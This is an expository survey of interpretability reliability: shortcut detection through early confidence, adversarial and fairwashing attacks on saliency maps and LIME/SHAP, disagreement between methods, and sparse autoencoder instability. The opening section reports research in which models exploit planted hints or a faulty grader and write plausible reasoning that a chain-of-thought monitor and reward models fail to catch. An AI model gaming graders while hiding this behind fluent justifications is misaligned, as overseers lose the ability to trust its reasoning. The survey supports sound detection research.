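In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) looked for signs of a shortcut that do not depend on what the model writes. They tested three small models, with three to four billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on predicting what computer code does. They created shortcuts in three ways. Some prompts began with a sentence attributing the correct answer to a Stanford professor. Others included the answer without comment, for example as the question number, and the researchers trained the model until it exploited the pattern. The third method was to train the model with a faulty marking program, which in mathematics accepted any answer divisible by 5. They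 counted a response as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the faulty marking.

Their method interrupts the reasoning after each step, inserts a marker that opens the answer, and looks at the probabilities p(v) that the model gives to every possible next piece of text v. The confidence at that point is the negative entropy

$$C = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v),$$

which is close to zero if the model has settled on one continuation and strongly negative if many are still open. In ordinary reasoning, confidence rose gradually as the steps accumulated. In shortcut reasoning it was often high from the beginning, so the later steps had contributed little to the choice of answer. The method flags a response if its confidence, taken over the whole course of the reasoning, is above a threshold.

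For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the written reasoning and look for mistakes, inconsistencies or deception. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of shortcuts found. Each range covers the three models.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the reasoning | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.63–0.66 | 0.73–0.79 |
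| Mathematics, unmarked answer | 0.59–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Mathematics, faulty marking | 0.60–0.62 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.59–0.63 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Code, unmarked answer | 0.22–0.38 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Code, faulty marking | 0.38–0.52 | 0.73–0.80 |

Flagging every response would score 0.67 on a set where half the responses were shortcuts. By that standard, reading the reasoning was of little use, and early confidence was no better for code with the professor's hint. Early confidence worked well for mathematics when training had instilled the shortcut. The comparison somewhat favours early confidence, because the researchers set its threshold using labelled examples of shortcuts, much as Cardozo and colleagues trained their detector. A stronger model than GPT-4o might also do better at reading the reasoning.

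Early confidence also does not prove that a model used a shortcut. The mathematics problems were difficult, so a small model whose confidence was high from the start had probably not worked out the answer. A more capable model may have high confidence from the start because it is able to answer the same question without the hint. Developers could distinguish the two cases by removing the hint and asking again, but only if they knew the hint was there.

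Zhang and colleagues also gave the responses to reward models, which score the quality of answers and often guide further training. Among the responses these models accepted, the share that were correct exceeded the share that were free of shortcuts by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.2 in code. According to the researchers, reasoning written to justify an answer the model already has is often more fluent than reasoning used to find one. Training on such scores could therefore reward plausible explanations while the model continues to use the shortcut.

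## Explanations that change when the prediction does not

In the experiments with planted features, researchers tested whether an explanation highlights what a model relies on, and they mostly took each input's explanation as fixed. But many explanations change a great deal when the change to the input is invisible and the prediction stays the same. Two X-rays could look identical and get the same diagnosis, while the saliency map highlights the lung in one and the shoulder in the other.

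### A definition and a measure

Whether an explanation is fragile depends on what should stay the same, which changes it should withstand, and how much variation is acceptable. Let e(x) be the explanation of input x, ŷ(x) the predicted label, C(x) the set of changed inputs under consideration, D a measure of the difference between two explanations, and t the tolerance. The explanation is fragile at x if C(x) contains some x′ for which

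$$\hat y(x') = \hat y(x) \quad\text{and}\quad D\big(e(x), e(x')\big) > t.$$

For a saliency map, C(x) might contain every image that differs from x by at most 8 brightness levels out of 256 at each pixel. D might count how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels drop out of the top 1,000, and t might be 200. The same map can be stable if C(x) contains a few copies of x with random noise added, and fragile if it contains alterations found by a deliberate search. The scheme also covers changes to the model or the explanation method, since explanations can differ between training runs and between methods.

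A measure that needs no fixed tolerance is the local Lipschitz constant, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed for explanations:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The local Lipschitz constant of an explanation at an input x is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a distance r of x. If it is 50, a step of length 0.01 can change the list of scores by up to 0.5. No value is right for every purpose, and doubling all the scores doubles the constant, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods whose scores are on the same scale. Researchers also have to search for the nearby input that gives the largest ratio with a limited number of trials (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP), so their estimates can be too low but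 not too high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a stricter version, with one constant for all pairs of inputs, among the axioms proposed for attribution methods. Plain gradients do not satisfy it in practice.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explained a linear classifier stably, but that their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. LIME was especially unstable on handwritten digits, which they attribute to the fact that it scores whole patches. They also searched for a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter the gradient map as much as possible. The two photographs looked almost the same, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the maps were very different.

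Some explanations change even when the input does not, because the method draws random samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases and counted how many of the top-ranked features had clearly separate scores across runs. SHAP's scores were nearly identical in every run on two of four datasets. DiCE, which looks for altered inputs that would receive a different prediction, was much less stable. When it explained a random forest on one dataset, a baseline that assigned scores at random was at least as stable in 82% of cases. Sampling noise is the easiest kind of instability to deal with, since users can measure it by repeating the explanation and can often reduce it by drawing more samples.

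A low score on any of these measures is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same explanation for every input would have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

### Searching for the worst small change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how to find such changes systematically. Their attack looks for an alteration δ that solves

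$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(e(x),\,e(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x),$$

where the first condition means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. The attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the explanations, and keeps the most different result that still has the original label. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that initially ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third draws the scores into a region that the attacker has chosen.

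They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. They mainly used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly.

As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 8 brightness levels at every pixel. For all three methods, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. About 20 would have stayed by chance, since a photograph of the usual size has about 50,000 pixels. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did, without changing the label or significantly changing the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the most robust method against them. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three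 maps to a cloud above the truck.

The overlap among top pixels overstates how much a viewer would see the maps change. Random noise reshuffled the pixels within small areas but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that the movement of the centre of mass matched the visible change better. The deliberate attacks, rather than the random noise, therefore show how misleading a map can become. The result for random noise is a reason not to read much into individual pixels.

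Explanations based on influential training examples were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues retrained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers, reaching 97.5% accuracy on held-out pictures. They then altered 200 test pictures, each to reduce the influence of its three most influential training examples. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels, an average of only two of the five most influential examples stayed in the top five. For one sunflower picture, the most influential examples changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

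### How curvature separates the explanation from the output

For a small step δ, a smooth function and its gradient change by approximately

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta,$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the function curves. If δ is at right angles to the gradient, the first expression is zero, so the output hardly changes. Nothing makes the second expression zero as well. In a photograph with 150,000 colour values, 149,999 independent directions are at right angles to the gradient, and an attacker needs only one in which the function curves sharply. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere and nobody can attack it in this way.

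High dimension makes the problem worse, because many tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model f(x) = g(w·x), where g is a curved function and w is a list of weights. The attack δ = ε·sign(w) changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, that sum is √d, or about 387 for 150,000 values. This is consistent with their finding that the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to attack. But this simple model doesn't explain how the ranking of importance scores changes, because the attack multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The attack also changes the model's output, whereas in deeper networks the direction that changes the explanation most can be at right angles to the direction that changes the prediction most.

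The function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\,\sin(10{,}000\,x_2)$$

shows the effect with two features. The second term is never larger than 0.01, so x₁ determines the output almost completely. The gradient in x₁ is always 1, but the gradient in x₂ is 100·cos(10,000·x₂), which swings between 100 and −100. The table shows what happens near x₂ = 0 when x₁ is 1.

| x₂ | Output | Gradient in x₁ | Gradient in x₂ |
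|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000157 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.000314 | 1.00 | 1 | −100 |

The output is the same in the first and last rows, but the gradient in x₂ has the opposite sign. A saliency map, which ignores the sign, would give x₂ a hundred times the score of x₁ in the first row and a score of zero in the second. The gradient changes this much because the second derivative in x₂ reaches one million.

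### Whether the changed explanation is wrong

The gradient in the first row is correct: an extremely small change in x₂ moves the output a hundred times as much as the same change in x₁. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly attribute the fragility in their own results to the network, because the saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images.

The mistake is to treat the gradient as a measure of how much the model relies on each feature. A person who asks which feature the model relies on usually wants to know how the output would change if a feature changed by a realistic amount. If both features can vary by 0.1, x₁ can move the output by 0.1 and x₂ by no more than 0.02. The model therefore does not rely mainly on x₂, even though the output is steepest in x₂ at that point. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would measure reliance well here, giving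 x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of at most 0.01.

In other cases the changed explanation contains important information about the model. Most image networks contain units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. This makes the network's output piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. Suppose a wolf classifier's score is the larger of two numbers, one for snow and one for a muzzle. If snow scores 0.70 and the muzzle 0.69, the gradient highlights only the snow. If the muzzle's score rises to 0.71, the gradient highlights only the muzzle, although the output has changed by only 0.01. Each explanation correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the input but omits the other cue, which alone would have produced nearly the same output. Both explanations together give more information about the classifier than either one alone.

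Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains. They imagine an image classifier that relies on the object in every picture and on background noise in only some. They think someone debugging the classifier may reasonably want an exact account that includes the noise. If the purpose is also to understand the phenomenon behind the data, they argue, the explanation should keep to features that the model uses consistently across similar inputs, and may need to be more stable than the model. The debugging standard seems right for checking whether a model relies on spurious features, because an explanation that omits features the model uses inconsistently could also omit a shortcut.

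### Explanations made to order

An attacker can also choose what the new explanation will show. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to minimise

$$\|e(x')-e^{*}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2,$$

where x′ is the altered image, e* is the explanation they wanted, f is the list of the network's class scores, and γ sets how strongly the attack protects those scores. They made the explanation of a dog picture look like that of a cat picture, and in another case made it spell out that somebody had manipulated it. The attack worked on six attribution methods, with 100 images for each. No image changed its class, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

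Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on such manipulation for the gradient n(x) scaled to length 1. For two inputs p and q with the same output, in a network of smooth units and under mild conditions,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,q)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,q).$$

Here d(p,q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along which the output stays constant, λ_max is the greatest curvature of the surface of constant output, C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply each unit bends. Lowering β tightens the limit. The path from p to q can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, so images that look almost identical can have very different explanations.

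These attacks need access to each input. A developer who wants to hide a model's bias can instead alter the model once, so that it gives misleading explanations for every input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this by exploiting the artificial copies of an input that both methods create. The copies combine feature values in ways that real cases do not, so a simple classifier can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a model that applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to the rest:

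$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{biased rule}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \text{harmless rule}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The biased rule used only race to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida and violent crime in 1,994 American communities, and only gender to predict the credit risk of 1,000 German loan applicants. The harmless rule used one or two decoy features. The table shows the share of test cases in which the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still matched the biased rule's prediction.

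| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same prediction (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Violent crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The attack on LIME succeeded almost completely, and the altered model agreed with the biased rule on every test case. The evidence against SHAP is weaker because the altered model disagreed with the biased rule on 9% to 25% of cases, so its predictions changed along with its explanations. With two decoys, SHAP also still ranked race as the most important feature in about three cases in ten. The attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, which suggests that using both methods would have exposed the altered model.

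Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such deception is possible for gradient-based methods as well. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a single decision:

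$$0.9\,\text{gender}+0.1\,\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{taxes})$$

The gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanation suggests that the bank considers only money. For an applicant with an income of 1, multiplying each weight by its feature gives 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. Together they contribute 0.1, far less than gender, so scoring income and taxes as a group would reveal the bias. If the tax rate changed, the decisions would change too.

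Real data have many such constraints. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Suppose each input has D values but the data vary in far fewer independent directions, d. Training and testing constrain the model's response only along those d directions. The gradient covers all D, so most of it describes behaviour that was never trained or tested. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the data whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once the maps are suitably scaled. On three image datasets, they trained networks whose explanations showed the number 42 for every picture, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

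The same freedom affects models that nobody has manipulated. Anders and colleagues point out that training sets the gradient more or less at random in directions the data do not constrain, which is one reason gradient maps look noisy. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore have different explanations, which is another effect of underspecification.

Explanations drawn from inside the network can have the same problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained an image network so that entirely different pictures activated the units of one layer most strongly, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

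### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to smooth the explanation. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, cancels out sharp local variation. In the two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduces the gradient in x₂ from 100 to practically zero and leaves the gradient in x₁ at 1. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have a Lipschitz constant of at most

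$$L=\frac{\text{largest gradient of } f}{2\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the example, the formula gives about 50,000, compared with a million for the plain gradient. The guarantee is much weaker than the actual improvement, but it holds for every function with bounded gradients.

SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 passes through the network. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained similar results in one pass by replacing each unit with a smoother version (β of around 1) when computing the explanation. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and attackers who knew about the smoothing had much less success. However, the map then describes the smoothed network, so if the real network relies on a fine pattern, smoothing can hide that pattern along with the noise.

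Anders and colleagues instead remove the part of the gradient that points away from the data. In the bank example, this gives the original and altered classifiers the same explanation. For images, the method first requires estimating the directions in which the data vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, and they describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

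Developers can also make the model itself smoother. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that the more likely a model is to be smooth around its inputs, the more likely several methods, including SHAP, are to give similar explanations for similar inputs. One way to encourage smoothness is to add a penalty on curvature to the training objective, such as

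$$\text{training error}+\lambda\,\|H(x)\|^2,$$

which would quickly remove the ripple from the two-feature example, where H reaches one million. But the penalty produces a different model, so it cannot help anyone explain a model that is already in use. It may also reduce accuracy if some of the sharp variation carried real information about the label.

More recent work certifies explanations, meaning that it proves how far the input can change before the explanation does. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, reduce each map to two categories, the top K% of pixels and the rest. They then explain 100 noisy copies of the image. If a pixel falls into the same category in clearly more than a share τ of the copies, it keeps that category for every change to the image of total length below

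$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Pixels that switch category too often receive no certificate.

Anani and colleagues applied this to twelve attribution methods and five ImageNet networks. In maps computed at the input pixels, plain gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods had almost no certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did better. These two also best balanced stability with highlighting the right object. When they computed plain gradients at the network's last spatial layer instead, they could certify a large share of the pixels, but only because the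 maps showed nearly the same grid for every image. Those maps located the object no better than chance.

The certified distance is also short. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues added has a total length of about 12, roughly 120 times the certified 0.10. Certifying a longer distance requires more smoothing noise, which left fewer pixels certified for most methods. The certificate applies to the smoothed two-category map, not to the method's original map.

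Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different property, which they also call stability. They keep only the parts of an image that the explanation selects, add up to r further parts at random, and measure how often the prediction stays the same. This tests whether the selected parts are enough to secure the prediction. In one example, the parts that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changed the answer to "coral reef". An explanation can pass this test and still change completely after a small change to the input, so the test does not measure fragility as defined above.

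The certificate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the same bound that links a test score to the true error rate. To estimate the share of unchanged predictions to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs of the model, or 738 if both ε and δ are 0.05. An earlier method guaranteed that no addition of up to r parts would change the prediction, but it had to replace the classifier with an average over copies of the image with random parts missing. Extending that guarantee to just two added patches meant keeping only a quarter of the image on average, which made the classifier considerably less accurate. Jin and colleagues can certify the original classifier, and they found that milder averaging often improved stability at little cost in accuracy. But their test has the same weakness as deleting highlighted words from code, since it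 runs the model on images with most patches blanked out.

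## Explanations that differ between methods, training runs and datasets

An explanation can change even when the input doesn't. Two methods may explain the same prediction differently, and retraining the model or the explanation tool may change the explanation even when the output stays the same. A method may also become more or less faithful when the model's inputs come from a new source. In some of these cases, the explanation changes although the model has not.

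### Conflicting methods in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the scores directly, since a LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model and a SHAP score is a share of the output. They instead compared which five to ten features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

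The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the features that have the same position in both lists. For a classifier of news articles, with k = 11 words, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This exaggerates the disagreement, because a new word at the top of one list moves all the others down. Two lists that share ten of their eleven words can therefore have a rank agreement of zero. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP (a common version of SHAP) ranked patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

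The pattern was clearer on a dataset on criminal defendants that had only seven features. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with "gradient × input", which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The disagreements probably didn't come from careless approximation, which would be unlikely to split the methods into two consistent pairs.

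A second study asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to compare pairs of explanations for that dataset. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Matching intuition is a poor reason to choose an explanation, as the wolf classifier illustrates.

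Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 practitioners who said they encountered disagreements in their own work, 86% either used personal rules of thumb to settle them (seven people) or had no way to settle them (five). The other two tried to measure faithfulness.

### How correct methods can disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all do the same kind of thing. Each finds the simple function g that best approximates the model f around the input x₀:

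$$g^{*}=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

G is the set of linear functions, ξ is a random change to the input, and Z, the distribution of those changes, defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how much f and g differ in either their outputs or their gradients. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ. The table leaves out the eighth method, a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise.

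| Method | Inputs over which it approximates the model | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ with vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ with normally distributed noise | Gradient |
| Gradient × input | x₀ scaled down very slightly | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | x₀ multiplied by anything from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to x₀ | Output |
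| KernelSHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature at a time set to zero | Change in output |

Explanation methods can disagree even on a linear model. For example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ has an output of 2.3 at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The gradient scores are 3 and 1, which puts x₁ first. Gradient × input gives 0.3 and 2, which puts x₂ first, as do integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion if zero stands for a missing feature. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but the gradient measures the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, while the other scores measure how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. This difference accounts for the two groups of methods in the data on defendants.

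When the model is curved, the size of the neighbourhood matters as well. Han and colleagues prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation g* fits the model over one neighbourhood, there is another over which its largest error is at least

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f,g,0,x),$$

the worst error of the best simple function. The proof finds the input on which g* does worst and draws a neighbourhood that includes it. That input may be very far from x₀, so the theorem does not rule out a method that works well in every neighbourhood a user cares about. Its practical lesson is that "which method is best?" has no answer until somebody has said which changes to the input matter.

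Deletion tests cannot settle which method is right either. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is good. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best when the altered inputs resembled those over which its methods approximate the network.

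When explanation methods answer different questions, disagreement between them is no evidence that one is unfaithful. A developer can often say which question they need answered. If they want to know how the model will behave at a hospital that doesn't use tags, they should remove the tag from the image rather than compute a gradient with respect to its brightness. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks when the methods share a neighbourhood around the input, as LIME and KernelSHAP nearly do. It is weaker still if developers have trained the model to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a way to do this, with the amount of disagreement as a setting in training.

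A local explanation may tell a user little even if every method agrees on it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation at one input narrows down what the model could be, for a user who already knows the model's output there. It finds that explanations from common methods do not narrow this down further unless the user can also assume that the model is simple or robust.

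### A ranking of networks that depends on the method

Conflicts between methods also affect comparisons between models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared how much the explanations of three image networks changed during training. The networks had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and Elangovan and Ting trained them further to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They adjusted only the final layer for ten epochs (passes through the data), then all layers for ten more.

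They then compared each network's heatmaps from epoch 8 with its heatmaps from epoch 19. Of the 3,354 test images, they used only the 2,430 that all three networks had classified correctly in both phases, so that corrected mistakes could not account for changes in the maps. "Stability" here means that a map changes little with further training, whereas in work on fragile explanations it usually means that a map changes little when the input is slightly altered.

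They made the heatmaps with two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Both combine the activity of a late layer with gradients that show how it affects the class score. LayerCAM weights every position in the layer separately, while Grad-CAM++ also uses higher derivatives and pools them over the whole image. If M₈ and M₁₉ are the regions that score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap is

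$$\frac{|M_{8}\cap M_{19}|}{|M_{8}\cup M_{19}|}.$$

The table gives the average overlaps. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Network | Test AUC | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 had the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody can call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. They want researchers to test such claims with at least two methods and regulators to require developers to specify which one they use. Some people object that disagreement is to be expected because methods measure different things. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this, and reply that it is why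 one method cannot support a general claim.

The conclusion is sound, but the reversal is smaller than the averages suggest. ResNet50V2 came last under both methods. The averages give rare classes extra weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53% of the result despite making up only 4% of the test images. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which the researchers class as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is 0.127. Pneumonia is the only class for which the order of these two networks reverses. DenseNet201 was ahead under both methods for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 was ahead under both for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The overall order reversed because InceptionV3's overlap fell in every class from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's hardly changed. Tuberculosis and normal images account for about two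 thirds of the fall in InceptionV3's weighted average.

The networks also differed more than their AUCs suggest. After the second phase, DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4% of test images, while the other two each misclassified 2.7%. Between the two epochs, InceptionV3's F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.97, while DenseNet201's barely changed. Maps may change for good reason while a network is still learning.

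The experiment used only two methods, both based on gradients at a late layer, so it cannot show how LIME or SHAP would rank the networks. The theorem about neighbourhoods, which Elangovan and Ting cite in support, does not explain the result, because Han and colleagues explicitly exclude Grad-CAM++ from their framework.

### Retraining the model

A similar ambiguity arises when developers retrain a model from a different random seed. An underspecified training procedure can produce one pneumonia classifier that relies on the lungs and another that relies on the hospital tag, even though both have the same test score. Faithful explanations of the two should differ. A method that gave both the same heatmap would hide which one relies on the tag, information that a new hospital needs.

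But explanations can also differ between models that behave identically on all realistic inputs, because training barely constrains gradients in directions in which the data never vary. Developers can tell the two situations apart by making the same change to the same images, such as removing the tag, and running both models on the results. If only one model's output changes, the models rely on different features. Either way, a reassuring explanation of one model is not evidence about its retrained successor, even if their test scores are identical.

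### Retraining the explanation tool

Work on sparse autoencoders avoids this ambiguity because researchers retrain only the tool and leave the model as it is. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can hope to interpret, which is difficult with single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. It turns the activity **h** of one layer into a long list **z**, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then reconstructs **h** from that list:

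$$\mathbf z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf h+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and training brings ĥ as close as possible to **h**. Each entry of **z** is a latent, and its column in W_dec is the pattern of activity it represents. Many papers call latents "features", but they are patterns inside the model rather than properties of the input. Researchers describe a latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

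If autoencoders uncovered the model's own building blocks, runs with different seeds should find the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with the same language model and the same data in the same order. They matched latents one to one between two runs, maximising the average similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

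Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their about 33,000 latents. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in no other. Training for longer increased the overlap, while using larger autoencoders or allowing more latents to be active at once reduced it. An older design that penalises activity, instead of keeping a fixed number of the strongest latents, gave more consistent results.

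Many of the latents without a partner were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. When used to predict which texts activate the latent, its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent's nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. So a clear description is not evidence that the same latent would appear in another run. Another autoencoder might also have a latent for a suspected shortcut that the first one lacks.

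The language model was identical in every run, so this variation is not evidence that the model works in several different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the variation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimating how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%.

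The researchers then switched off latents of each kind and fed the reconstructed activity back into GPT-2. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely these latents are active. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Individually they rarely recurred, but together they occupied much the same region of the activity in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can each describe every position on a flat surface with two axes without choosing the same axes. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data by confining 20 of 100 known patterns to a plane. Autoencoders recovered those 20 only about a quarter of the time, but recovered the other 80 almost every time.

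Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises like this. Longer training does not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions of the latents could still score well, but very few of the latents were stable. Checking whether latents recurred across seeds therefore revealed a failure that was not apparent from their descriptions.

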